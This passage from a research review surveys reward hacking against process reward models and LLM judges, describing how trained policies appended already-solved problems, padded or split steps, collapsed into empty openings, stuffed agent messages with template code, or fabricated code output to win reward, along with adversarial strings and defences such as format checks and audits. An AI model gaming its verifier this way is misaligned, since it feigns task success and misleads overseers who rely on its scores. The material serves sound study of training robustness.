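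In one case, the policy answered 2.5 when the right answer was 204. It then correctly multiplied a row of two numbers by −1/2 and repeated the multiplication. The verifier scored this appended problem instead of the real one and gave the full reward of 1.

With step-level verifiers, the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy on MATH and the AIME competition fell to nearly zero. With a verifier that gave only a final verdict, the same collapse happened later, at about update 400.

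The remedy was a format check: a solution gets no reward unless it has exactly one pair of answer tags, exactly one boxed answer, and no text after the answer. A solution with an appended problem has a second answer, so it fails even if the verifier would have accepted it. Rahman and colleagues point to step penalties as the safeguard against splitting under selective advantage and merging under the global step reward, but they give no formula.

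### How the variants compared

The accuracies below are averages over a 500-problem subset of MATH and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. The figures for the global step reward and selective advantage appear to come from runs with step penalties.

| Reward | Exploit | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Process-aware | Appended problems, without the format check | 41.1 |
| Step-augmented | Splitting | Lowest of the four |
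| Selective advantage | Splitting, without step penalties | 44.0 |
| Global step reward | Merging, without step penalties | 41.2 |
| Match with known answers | None reported | 38 |

The verifier's verdict therefore worked better as a reward than checking answers. The paper's final results, which use greedy decoding, are higher on the same three benchmarks but show a similar gap (45.1% against 42.3%). On six benchmarks, the figures are 47.4% and 43.9%. Selective advantage's lead of about three points over the process-aware reward is less certain because two of the three scores come from AIME, which has only 30 problems a year. Solving one more AIME problem moves the average by 1.1 points.

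In one control run, rewards assigned by coin flip left accuracy at its starting value of 29.7%, so the gains did not come from training as such. In a second, rewarding agreement with the majority of the 16 solutions worked at first, but after 150 updates the policy collapsed into giving identical wrong answers.

The verifier's written reasons made a large difference. With the process-aware reward, a verifier that marked steps without giving reasons led to only 34.0% accuracy, and one that gave only a verdict led to 33.5%. Yet the verifier that marked steps without reasons had scored higher on ProcessBench than the one that gave them, 67.5 against 65.7, so choosing between these two by that static test would have meant training with the worse one.

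### What counts as a step

The policy can split or merge steps because it controls what counts as a step, and researchers have not agreed on a definition. *TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping reasoning early, notes this lack of consensus, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls the definition of a step a frequently overlooked problem.

**Fixed delimiters.** Most researchers split the text into steps by simple rules, usually at double line breaks. *PDCR* (2026), a paper on image reasoning, notes that such rules need little compute and work with any model. But they often split the text in the wrong place. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows a model putting blank lines around its equations, so that an explanation and its equation become separate steps. According to the survey, a PRM may then penalize a valid partial step only because the text was split badly.

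The problem gets worse as solutions get longer. Xiong and colleagues found that most open models that reason at length before answering produce more than 150 steps by this rule, each about 30 tokens long. One fatal mistake in 150 steps lowers the share of correct steps by only 0.7 percentage points.

**Required tags** can make the steps more meaningful. Xiong and colleagues had a large model divide correct solutions into chunks that each serve a single purpose, then fine-tuned smaller models to write their solutions in tagged chunks. The average number of steps fell while accuracy stayed about the same:

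| Policy | Steps, line breaks → tags | Accuracy on MATH problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.6 → 6.0 | 44.2 → 44.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.9 → 6.8 | 73.3 → 73.3 |

*Beyond the First Error* (2025) describes a similar method for longer reasoning. It replaces all line breaks with spaces, has a language model divide the text again, and trains a policy on the result. But with either method the policy still writes the boundaries itself, so it may learn to misuse them during reinforcement learning. Rahman and colleagues' policy learned to misuse tags this way even though it had first learned to use them properly.

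**Segmentation by the verifier** would remove the policy's direct control over step boundaries. Rahman and colleagues' verifier partly did this when it split one-step solutions, but their reward still counted tags. If the reward used the verifier's step count instead, the policy would gain nothing by omitting tags, though it could still influence the count by writing more text. The verifier can also make mistakes when dividing the text.

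A program can also end steps where the policy is uncertain about the next token. *AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) ends a step wherever the policy gave its chosen token a low probability, with a threshold that selects about 2% of tokens. Splitting at line breaks would miss most of these points. In the paper's mathematics data, only 2.7% of the selected tokens were line breaks, while 21% were inside mathematical expressions, which made up less than 4% of the text.

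The position of step boundaries had little effect on choosing among finished solutions. When Liu and colleagues scored solutions at five random positions instead of at line breaks or low-confidence tokens, best-of-64 accuracy changed by at most 1.1 points for any of four PRMs. They ranked each solution by its lowest score and did not train a policy against these PRMs, so the test provides little evidence about splitting steps when scores are averaged.

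*PRPO* (2026) uses a similar signal in reinforcement learning. It cuts each solution at the k points where uncertainty about the next token spikes most, keeping a minimum distance between cuts. If k is the same for every solution, the policy cannot gain by adding or removing steps, but it might still shift where the cuts fall. The paper reports that the spikes became more pronounced during training, although a fall in uncertainty could have made the cuts less reliable.

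**Token-level credit** eliminates steps but requires the verifier to make finer distinctions. Liu and colleagues tested this in search by using a PRM to choose among the most probable next tokens whenever the policy had low confidence. On GSM8K, their best PRM raised a Mistral policy's accuracy from 77.1% to 79.5%, while two PRMs trained on conventional steps lowered it to 75.7% and 75.1%. All three improved the same policy's accuracy on the harder MATH problems.

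Averaging over tokens would also let the policy control the denominator by changing the solution's length. A 20-token mistake makes up a quarter of an 80-token solution but only 5% of a 400-token one. Progress rewards avoid this because their total doesn't depend on how the solution is divided into steps. But if the algorithm then subtracts an average from every step, as with the global step reward, the number of steps matters again.

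## Filler, fluent errors and empty answers that verifiers accept

Clipping step scores, averaging them or taking their minimum cannot correct errors in the scores themselves. Some verifiers give high scores to false steps that read well, and some to sentences that contain no mathematics. An untrained policy rarely gives answers made up entirely of such text, so static tests contain few of them, but training can make them common.

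Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, use a standard result to show how. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy chooses each step with probability proportional to

original probability × exp(score/β)

Suppose a policy opens with a certain empty sentence once in 1,000 attempts, and the verifier scores that sentence 0.9 and every alternative 0.3. The best policy writes the empty sentence 29% of the time with β = 0.1 and 99% of the time with β = 0.05.

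### How a verifier learns the look of good reasoning

In ordinary solutions, text that looks like sound reasoning usually is sound. Agrawal and colleagues counted the labels in PRM800K and found that 73.1% of the steps but only 14.2% of the solutions are correct. Most wrong solutions contain several good steps before the first bad one. Standard training fits the verifier to these labels one step at a time. If the verifier cannot determine whether a step is right, its best prediction is the overall share of correct steps, about 0.73, which passes a threshold of 0.5.

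The same paper compares how often several verifiers accept right steps and reject wrong ones on PRMBench, a benchmark of step-level errors:

| Verifier | Right steps accepted (%) | Wrong steps rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM, 7B | 95 | 31 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 58 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52 | 74 |

The Qwen PRM accepted 69% of the wrong steps. GenPRM has the opposite bias, so leniency is common among verifiers but not universal. The researchers measured the imbalance in PRM800K, not in each verifier's own training data, so it is a likely but unproven cause of the leniency.

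In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler features, to study Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. Of the reasoning features they analysed, 80% responded to formatting, such as whitespace and punctuation, rather than mathematical content. This count doesn't measure how much each feature affects the score. But the researchers also found that PRMs helped ordinary mathematics models and didn't help models trained to reason at length, sometimes making their results worse. Those models write in a different style, with remarks about their own thinking that standard solutions lack.

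### A step can be right and still be useless

A verifier that checks only for errors can reward empty text without making a mistake. In the pen problem, the first line of Solution B is true but only restates the question. If a solution contained only that line, its lowest step score would be 0.98, compared with 0.80 for Solution A, which is complete and correct. A policy trained to maximize the lowest step score would therefore get a higher reward for writing only that line than for writing Solution A.

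A verifier that estimates the chance of success can still give an empty opening a high score, because on an easy problem that chance may remain close to 1. As with PURE's empty answers, the opening's score doesn't depend on whether anything follows.

### Fixed edits to finished solutions

*Reward Under Attack*, presented at ICML in 2026, tests both kinds of verifier under increasing pressure. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first wrong step, so the researchers use its lowest step score. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which has 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions, estimates the chance of success, so they use its score for the last step.

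For the mildest test they built PRM-BiasBench, in which GPT-4o edits ProcessBench solutions or their questions in eight ways. Four kinds of edit change the wording and keep the reasoning. The other four break the reasoning or its link to the question. GPT-4o also checked the edits, and the researchers inspected those that moved a score by more than 0.5. The average changes in score were:

| Edit | Qwen PRM, 7B | Skywork PRM, 7B |
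|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Longer wording | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Shorter wording | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swapping in another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Changing the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Adding an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording a solution barely changes either PRM's scores, but both detect broken reasoning inconsistently. When GPT-4o added an unfounded assumption, the Qwen PRM's score tended to fall by about 1 or hardly at all. If every change had been exactly −1 or 0, the average of −0.78 would mean that 22% of the corrupted solutions received no penalty.

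The summary of *Reward Under Attack* overstates these results by calling current PRMs fluency detectors. Changing the numbers in a question leaves the solution just as fluent, but the Qwen PRM's score drops by 0.85. Removing the question has little effect, which suggests that this PRM mostly checks whether the text is consistent. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reached a similar conclusion after finding that removing the question hardly changed the scores of the reward models it tested, while altering the question's numbers changed them considerably. A consistent solution to the wrong problem may therefore pass, as it did when Rahman and colleagues' policy appended problems it had already solved.

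It is unclear whether Skywork or Qwen is better at penalizing a swapped question. The text of the ICML paper describes Skywork as doing so reliably, with score changes clustered around −0.8, and Qwen as mostly missing the swap. But the averages suggest the opposite. Skywork's changes have a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of its scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more.

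PRM scores that stay stable when a solution is reworded can still rise when steps are added. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) inserted redundant restatements into 4,687 solutions. The score rose by more than 10% in 47.6% of them with Qwen's PRM and in 11.8% with Skywork's 8-billion-parameter PRM. Adding confident words such as "clearly" raised scores that much in only 13.9% of cases with Qwen's PRM and 9.5% with Skywork's. The threshold is relative, so a solution with a very low score needs only a tiny rise to count.

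### Text optimized against the verifier

In a harsher test, the researchers behind PRM-BiasBench used a gradient-based search to find strings of tokens that raise a PRM's score for flawed solutions. They optimized each string on eight solutions to AIME 2024 problems, then tried it on eight solutions to AIME 2025 problems. With 100 added tokens, the average scores changed as follows:

| Verifier | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
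|---|---|---|
| Skywork PRM, 1.5B | 0.237 → 0.954 | 0.305 → 0.924 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 0.287 → 0.346 | 0.320 → 0.377 |
| Qwen PRM, 7B | 0.658 → 0.437 | 0.287 → 0.245 |

Only the small PRM failed badly. The strings that fooled it were mostly formatting tokens and connecting words such as "Therefore", and they worked almost as well on problems from another year. The larger Skywork model's scores changed little, perhaps because of its size.

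The researchers credit the lowest-score rule for the Qwen PRM's resistance, since text that raises one step's score may lower another's. But the search was meant to maximize the score and ended below the score of the unedited solutions, so it failed, and a better search might still find a string that works. Eight solutions is also a very small sample, and the Qwen PRM's average score for unedited solutions was 0.66 on one set and 0.29 on the other.

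This kind of search needs the verifier's weights, whereas a policy in training learns only from the scores. The search therefore explores the worst case, and a training run may never produce the same text.

### Two training runs and two kinds of failure

To see what a policy learns when PRM scores are the only reward, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems with GRPO. With the small Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one of the 30 problems. The policy wrote elaborate solutions that looked like serious mathematics but were wrong.

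With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with one sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The difference may arise because the two PRMs estimate different things. The empty sentence contains no error, so a PRM that detects errors has nothing to penalize. A PRM that estimates the chance of success should give a low score to a bare opening to an AIME problem, so the policy has to produce something that looks like progress. But the two PRMs also differ in size, training data and aggregation rule, and one run with each is not enough to separate these causes.

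Even a capable policy can collapse into empty text. Gadetsky and colleagues saw this in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that could already solve many of the problems it was given.

### How much of the gain was style

The elaborate solutions that the policy learned to write for the Skywork PRM might have contained better reasoning without reaching correct answers. To test this, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics, then scored them again.

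| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| From the policy before training | 0.246 |
| From the trained policy | 0.641 |
| From the trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that. The paper attributes this part, 43% of the gain, to style.

The figure is rough. A fair comparison would also reword the original policy's solutions, because rewording can lower any score a little. It lowered the larger Skywork PRM's scores on ordinary solutions by 0.02. If the smaller PRM's scores drop by as much, the share due to style falls to 38%. Training also favours text that the verifier happens to overrate, so almost any change to that text is likely to lower its score, even if the change doesn't affect style.

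The other 57% need not reflect better reasoning either. Rewording keeps the number of steps, their order and every false claim, so the verifier can still overrate a long, impressive argument that is wrong. With accuracy near zero, nothing else in the experiment indicates that the reasoning improved.

### A policy that could barely solve the problems

The accuracy figures also need careful reading, because a 1.5-billion-parameter policy starts close to zero and its accuracy can hardly fall. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the same family with more than four times as many parameters, solves only 12.3% of the AIME 2024 problems. The smaller policy's accuracy might have stayed near zero even with a perfect verifier. Training the same policy on the same problems but rewarding correct answers would show whether any improvement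 was possible.

In the Skywork run, the PRM's scores became badly wrong. The PRM was meant to estimate the chance of success, but it gave scores above 0.8 to solutions that were right at most 4% of the time. This is reward hacking, but it is weak evidence that training against a PRM destroys ability a policy already has.

Easier problems allow a better test. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 policies with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on MATH. Before training, the smaller policy solved 54% of the problems in at least one of its samples, so its accuracy could rise or fall. When the reward was a single score computed from a PRM's step scores, that score rose while the share of correct answers stayed flat.

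Their results also suggest that AIME solutions are unusually difficult for the verifier to judge. PRM scores separated right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well on a 500-problem subset of MATH, but much less well on olympiad-level problems and a harder training set, where many right solutions got low scores.

A clearer case of harm comes from agents, which act over many steps in an environment. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes training one against a PRM that had learned from 10,000 recorded attempts. The PRM's reward kept rising throughout training, but the agent's success rate rose and then fell.

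### Long wrong answers outside mathematics

Step labels reward wrong answers in other subjects too. In the short AAMAS paper *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) examined about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject test. The data came from an earlier project, VersaPRM, and labels each line of reasoning +1 if good and −1 if poor. The researchers added up each solution's labels, added 1 if the final answer was right, and looked for the solution with the highest total for each question.

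A wrong solution with nine good lines and two poor ones earns 9 − 2 = 7, while a right solution with five good lines earns 5 + 1 = 6. In the data, 10.6% of solutions had the highest total for their question, and about three in ten of those were wrong. The count may include questions with no right solution in the dataset, where a wrong one has to come first.

The researchers found these incentives in a fixed dataset, using its labels rather than a PRM's predictions, and did not train a policy. Summing the labels favors long solutions, just as it favors padded ones.

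Replacing the summed labels with Delta rewards did not remove the problem. Under Delta, 13.5% of all solutions were wrong and still had the top total. Forbes and colleagues propose two alternatives that left no such cases. One subtracts a solution's average step reward from each of its steps, so the step rewards add up to zero and only the final answer affects the total. The other lowers the step rewards in wrong solutions and raises them in right ones, just enough to keep every right solution ahead of the wrong ones. Both methods require knowing which final answers are right.

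A guarantee about a solution's total reward may not hold for the credit given to single steps. Suppose a poor line scores −1, a good line scores 1, and the solution's average score is subtracted from each line. If a solution has one poor line followed by one good line, the average is zero, and the good line's credit, which is the sum of rewards from that point on, is 1. If the policy adds four filler lines that also score 1, the average rises to 0.67 and each good line's reward falls to 0.33. The total is still zero, but the first good line's credit rises to 5 × 0.33, or 1.67. An algorithm that credits steps this way could still encourage filler after a mistake.

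### Judges that accept empty or unreadable answers

Even a verifier that is given the right answer can accept responses that contain no answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training a policy with a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as the judge. The judge was given the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and checked whether the response matched the reference. Training collapsed, with the policy's responses shrinking to fewer than 30 tokens and consisting of openings such as "Solution", which the judge accepted.

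The researchers then gave such openings to a range of judges. On one general reasoning dataset, the response "Thought process:" was accepted at these rates:

| Judge | Wrongly accepted (%) |
|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7 |
| GPT-o1 | 3.4 |
| Claude 4 | 0.5 |

Newer models have since replaced all of these, but theirs is a different kind of failure from the Qwen PRM's. "Thought process:" contains no error, so a high score could be justified from a verifier that looks only for errors. A judge that compares answers with a reference is wrong to accept it, because it matches no reference answer.

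Gaps in training data explain much of why judges accept empty responses. Ordinary solutions nearly always continue after the opening, so a judge trained on them has little chance to learn that an opening alone deserves no credit. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to a judge's training data. The judge then accepted almost none of the empty responses, including phrases that the fragments did not contain.

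A judge can also accept text that is too complicated for it to assess. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on a simulated phone. Its verifier compares every action that changes the phone's state with a reference action. It requires exact matches for items such as email identifiers and uses a language model to judge free text. In search tasks, the only action that changes the phone's state is the message that gives the user the answer.

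When the researchers used an early version of this verifier as a reward, the agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code. One task was to find the contact with whom the user had the most events. The judge accepted a message in which the agent announced a result, followed it with nested template commands, and never named anyone. In later runs, a general check on message style stopped the exploit.

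The paper doesn't report how often the trick worked. In its set of 450 hand-labelled attempts, 99% of those the verifier accepted were correct, but the attempts came from running various models on the benchmark's tasks, not from an agent trained against the verifier. The agent's code resembles the optimized strings that exploited the small Skywork PRM, except that the agent found it through ordinary training, without access to the verifier's weights.

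### Telling empty text from fluent error

Empty text and fluent errors can earn the same score, but different checks catch them. Empty text makes no false claims, so even a perfect error detector would pass the one-sentence answer that the Qwen PRM rewarded. Rewording that answer would not expose it either, because it would still be empty.

A policy that has learned to give empty responses is easy to notice because its responses are short and nearly identical and contain no final answer. A program can withhold reward from responses without an answer, but the policy may then learn to add a guess, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step. The answer is 6." That response is no longer empty, so someone or something has to check whether its answer is correct.

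Fluent errors require that kind of check from the start. The text has a normal length, a final answer and plausible steps, but at least one step is false. Format rules and length statistics don't detect the false step, and a stronger verifier does so only if it can judge that step, which the weaker one got wrong.

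## Testing a verifier before and during training

Developers train against a verifier when they have no easy way to measure the quality they want. This also makes reward hacking hard to detect, because the score rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting the verifier. Known answers give a partial check in mathematics, but there is often no answer key for explanations, medical advice or research.

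One way to study the problem is to use a task where a program can compute the true reward of every output. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses such a task, built from the rules that control what an AI agent may do.

### A task where a program can check every reason

The rules allow or block a request, such as an agent's attempt to send an email. Each request has ten features, including the tool, the user's role, the message's destination, and whether it contains credentials. The first matching rule decides whether the request is allowed. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can store the decision for every one.

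The policy being trained receives the request, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision. A program then identifies which features the explanation cites.

A set of features is sufficient if their values determine the decision regardless of the other features. A sufficient set is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any feature makes it insufficient. Suppose the only rule blocks messages that contain credentials and go to a public website. For such a message, those two features form a minimal sufficient reason. Adding the user's role leaves the set sufficient but no longer minimal.

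To find every minimal reason for a decision, the program does the following:

1. Go through the 1,024 possible sets of features, smallest first.
2. For each set, look up all requests that match the actual request on those features.
3. If they all lead to the same decision, record the set and skip every larger set that contains it.

Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason. Recall is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation cites, using whichever reason it covers best. The true reward is

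2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

minus penalties for excess length and for stating the wrong decision.

Late in one training run, the policy generated an explanation of why the rules had blocked an intern's email. It cited eight features, including the intern's role, the lack of authentication and two earlier violations. Only three were relevant, so precision was 0.375. Recall was 1 because the explanation covered a complete minimal reason, and the true reward was 0.55. The verifier in that run gave the explanation 1.00 because it checked only whether the cited features were sufficient, so adding irrelevant features to a sufficient set could not lower the score.

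### Four outcomes of training

Arunkumar and colleagues made seven kinds of imperfect verifier, each by changing one part of the exact reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against each for 150 updates, while the exact verifier scored every output in the background. The starting policy had a true reward of 0.731 on held-out rule sets. Two control runs trained with the exact reward reached 0.838 and 0.905.

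| Verifier | What is wrong with it | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.667 |
| Recall-only | Leaves out precision | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | Checks only the stated decision | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% / 15% / 30% | Randomly flips whether each feature counts as cited | 0.821 / 0.678 / 0.641 |
| Coarse features | Treats related features as one | 0.844 |
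| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the rules | 0.875 |
| Language model judge | Uses a language model to find the cited features | 0.865 |

The sufficiency and recall-only verifiers led to explanations padded with extra cited features. The sufficiency score rose to 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in this run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in a second run. The explanations became shorter, from 65 words to 57 in the first run, so a check on length would have missed the padding.

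The outcome-only verifier saturated. Almost every explanation stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 updates, all eight outputs in a group got the same reward, every advantage was zero, and the update was empty. Outcome rewards have this weakness more generally.

Noise diluted the training signal. With ten features, each with a 15% chance of being flipped, 80% of explanations contain at least one scoring error. Noise at similar rates does less harm when the reward is a single pass or fail. In programming runs from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best unit-test score was 0.892 when the verifier's rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection were both 5%, and 0.899 when both were 15%.

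The last three verifiers did little or no harm. They often gave the wrong score but mostly ranked explanations correctly. A second run with coarse features ended at 0.806 and one with outdated rules at 0.840, so the coarse verifier may have done slight harm.

The heaviest noise left the policy with a lower true reward than padding did. However, the noisy verifier's own score was even lower than the true reward, which would prompt a developer to investigate, while the sufficiency verifier's score was near-perfect.

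### Selection error and the signed gap

Before training, the researchers audited each verifier on explanations they had constructed, which ranged from faithful ones to ones that cited every feature or only irrelevant features. They calculated each verifier's selection error and signed gap. Selection error, which Sriraman and Block also use for best-of-N, is the probability that the verifier ranks the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. The signed gap is the average of the verifier's score minus the true reward. A verifier is optimistic if its gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

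Suppose three of the ten features form the only minimal reason for a decision, and the sufficiency verifier gives these scores:

| Explanation | True reward | Verifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| Cites exactly those three | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cites two of the three | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Cites all ten | 0.46 | 1.00 |

The verifier correctly ranks the first explanation above the second, ties the first with the third, and wrongly ranks the third above the second. The selection error is (0 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5, and the signed gap is (0 − 0.10 + 0.54)/3, or about +0.15.

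Training with a group baseline compares outputs with one another, so adding the same amount to every score has no effect. Selection error measures the scoring mistakes that do affect training. Its sign shows whether the verifier scores too high or too low, and a verifier that scores too high may be overrating something the policy can learn to do.

Shihab and colleagues separate the same two effects in PRMs by measuring how much an edit inflates scores and how much it weakens their correlation with correctness. For the *Math-Shepherd* PRM, reordering steps without breaking the logic lowered that correlation by 0.152, from an initial 0.381.

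### How well the audit predicted damage

Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the control runs' average true reward, 0.871, minus the reward after training against the imperfect verifier. They compared it with an audit on the kind of rule sets used in training. These are the values for the first run with each verifier:

| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | Updates with a signal | Damage |
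|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 55% | 0.204 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 50% | 0.179 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 9% | 0.158 |
| Coarse features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 94% | 0.027 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 100% | 0.051 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 100% | 0.193 |
| Noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 100% | 0.230 |
| Outdated rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 89% | −0.003 |
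| Language model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 83% | 0.006 |

The fitted relation is

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of updates with a signal

with β = 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the sufficiency verifier, this gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, close to the measured 0.204. For the outcome-only verifier it gives 0.07, less than half the actual damage. The share of updates with a signal has to come from a short pilot run, because the audit doesn't involve a policy.

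The paper concludes that optimistic errors do 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones, but that ratio depends on counting only the updates that had a signal. Refitting the paper's 13 runs to selection error alone gives slopes of about 0.60 for optimistic verifiers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones. For example, the recall-only verifier and the one with 15% noise had nearly the same selection error and did similar damage, but the recall-only verifier did it in half as many effective updates. The final results therefore give limited support to the paper's advice to choose a pessimistic verifier when in doubt. A stronger reason to choose one is that it is less likely to report success while quality falls.

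The size of the damage did not replicate when the researchers repeated the experiment with different training software and two models of about 4 billion parameters. The sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten new runs, and in seven the damage exceeded two standard errors. But it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. Differences in adapter size and numerical precision did not explain the gap. Optimistic verifiers again had the steeper slope, by a factor of 3.2 (uncertainty interval 1.0 to 10.5). The evidence supports the direction of the asymmetry and the rough ordering of verifiers, but not a formula for predicting damage elsewhere.

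The task is also narrow. When the researchers trained on nine real public access policies, most updates with the sufficiency verifier were empty and no verifier did measurable damage. Even an exactly computed reward can hide padding when most features are relevant. In a separate test on five other real policies, the model that had learned to pad cited nearly every feature. It had the highest combined score of the six models tested, 0.779, despite a precision of only 0.702, although the differences between models were within the margin of error.

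The researchers had also anticipated the weakness that the policy later exploited, since the audit's test explanations included some that cited every feature. Developers may not anticipate the weakness that their own policy will exploit.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) show in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that a rare, unanticipated verifier error can make a model's accuracy collapse. They trained models to add and subtract decimals with a verifier that accepted correct solutions but also any solution containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and still did the arithmetic, but its accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the policy wrote code and made up the output, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. This could happen even when the verifier wrongly accepted very few solutions at the start, and the verifier's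 overall error rate did not predict the outcome.

### Searching for weaknesses

A search can find failures that a fixed list of test cases misses. PRM-BiasBench, from *Reward Under Attack*, applies a fixed list of edits. The quality-diversity search by Shihab and Afrin changes its edits as it runs and keeps the worst failure of each type, whereas an ordinary search might return many versions of the same failure.

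Their archive of failures is a grid of 25 cells, for five kinds of edit at five sizes. The edits add a confident wrong conclusion, fake checking steps, formal language around a wrong result, a nearby wrong number, or repeated statements of a wrong answer. For each correct solution, the search tries one edit of each kind and then repeats this loop 40 times:

1. Pick a stored edit and change its kind or size.
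2. Confirm that the edited solution's final answer is wrong.
3. Score the edited solution with the PRM.
4. Store the edit if its cell is empty or if it raises the score more than the edit already there.

The 44 successful edits against Qwen's PRM with averaged scores fell into 10 of the 25 cells. In a control experiment, padding with filler and restatements of the goal produced 47 successes, which showed that padding didn't need to sound persuasive. Changing numbers or dropping steps without padding produced none.

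On 82 solutions to harder MATH problems, the search found 41 edits that exploited the verifier with averaged step scores and 19 with the lowest step score. The largest increase in score fell proportionally more, from 0.232 with the average to 0.020 with the minimum.

The search method was not essential. Because the grid is so small, trying every combination of kind and size found successful edits in 12 cells. A larger set of possible edits would better test whether the search is useful.

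### What the archive can certify

A developer might hope that finding and fixing failures in 96% of the cells leaves only 4% of the original risk. Shihab and Afrin prove that this does not follow for the worst case. Suppose a PRM has a proven limit of 0.02 on the score increase in 24 cells, while an edit in the last cell can still raise the score by 0.90. The average of the cells' worst increases is then at most

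0.96 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 0.90 = 0.055

and at most 4% of the cells exceed 0.02. But the worst case is still 0.90, and a policy in training may find it. In a simulated grid of 576 cells, repairing 96% of them still left one with 62% of the original maximum severity.

A limit on the worst case requires knowing how similar the untested edits are to the tested ones. It is

ε + L × r

where ε is the largest remaining increase among the tested edits, L is the most that the increase can change per unit of distance between edits, and r is the greatest distance from any possible edit to a tested one. For ordinary language, nobody has reliable values for L and r. The researchers put measured values into the formula only as an illustration. A search that finds no exploit in a cell also doesn't prove that none exists.

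A faulty test can make a verifier look robust. In one attempt to test a Skywork PRM, the code could not read the model's scores and returned zero for every solution, so no edit appeared to raise the score. The researchers excluded the result. Running the test code on a few solutions with known scores first would catch this kind of mistake.

The archive can also supply training data. After the researchers fine-tuned Qwen's PRM on exploits from the archive, a new search for exploits succeeded on 2 to 4 of 54 unseen problems, down from 8. The largest score increase fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212. Training on randomly chosen attacks worked at least as well, so the archive is mainly useful for showing which kinds of failure someone has looked for.

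### An agent whose score kept rising

Some failures appear only after the verifier's score and the true reward have risen together for a long time. This happened in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, where Sanjiban Choudhury trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The process reward model estimated the agent's chance of eventual success after each action.

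After update 400, the agent's success rate fell from 82% to 70%, while the PRM's score kept rising, even on validation data. Held-out tasks therefore don't expose reward hacking if the same verifier scores them.

Choudhury also trained several PRMs on different parts of the data to see whether an ensemble would reveal the problem, but all their scores rose during training, possibly because they had learned from similar attempts and had the same blind spots. Retraining the PRM on attempts by the updated agent worked better. Over three rounds, each with a new PRM, the success rate rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1%.

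### What to monitor during a run

The most direct safeguard is a set of problems with known answers that never contribute to the reward. If accuracy on them falls while the verifier's score rises, the developer can stop training and return to an earlier checkpoint. The set must be large enough to detect the change. With 100 problems and accuracy near 80%, one measurement has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so a 12-point drop is clear but a 3-point drop could be noise. Using the same problems each time makes small changes easier to detect.

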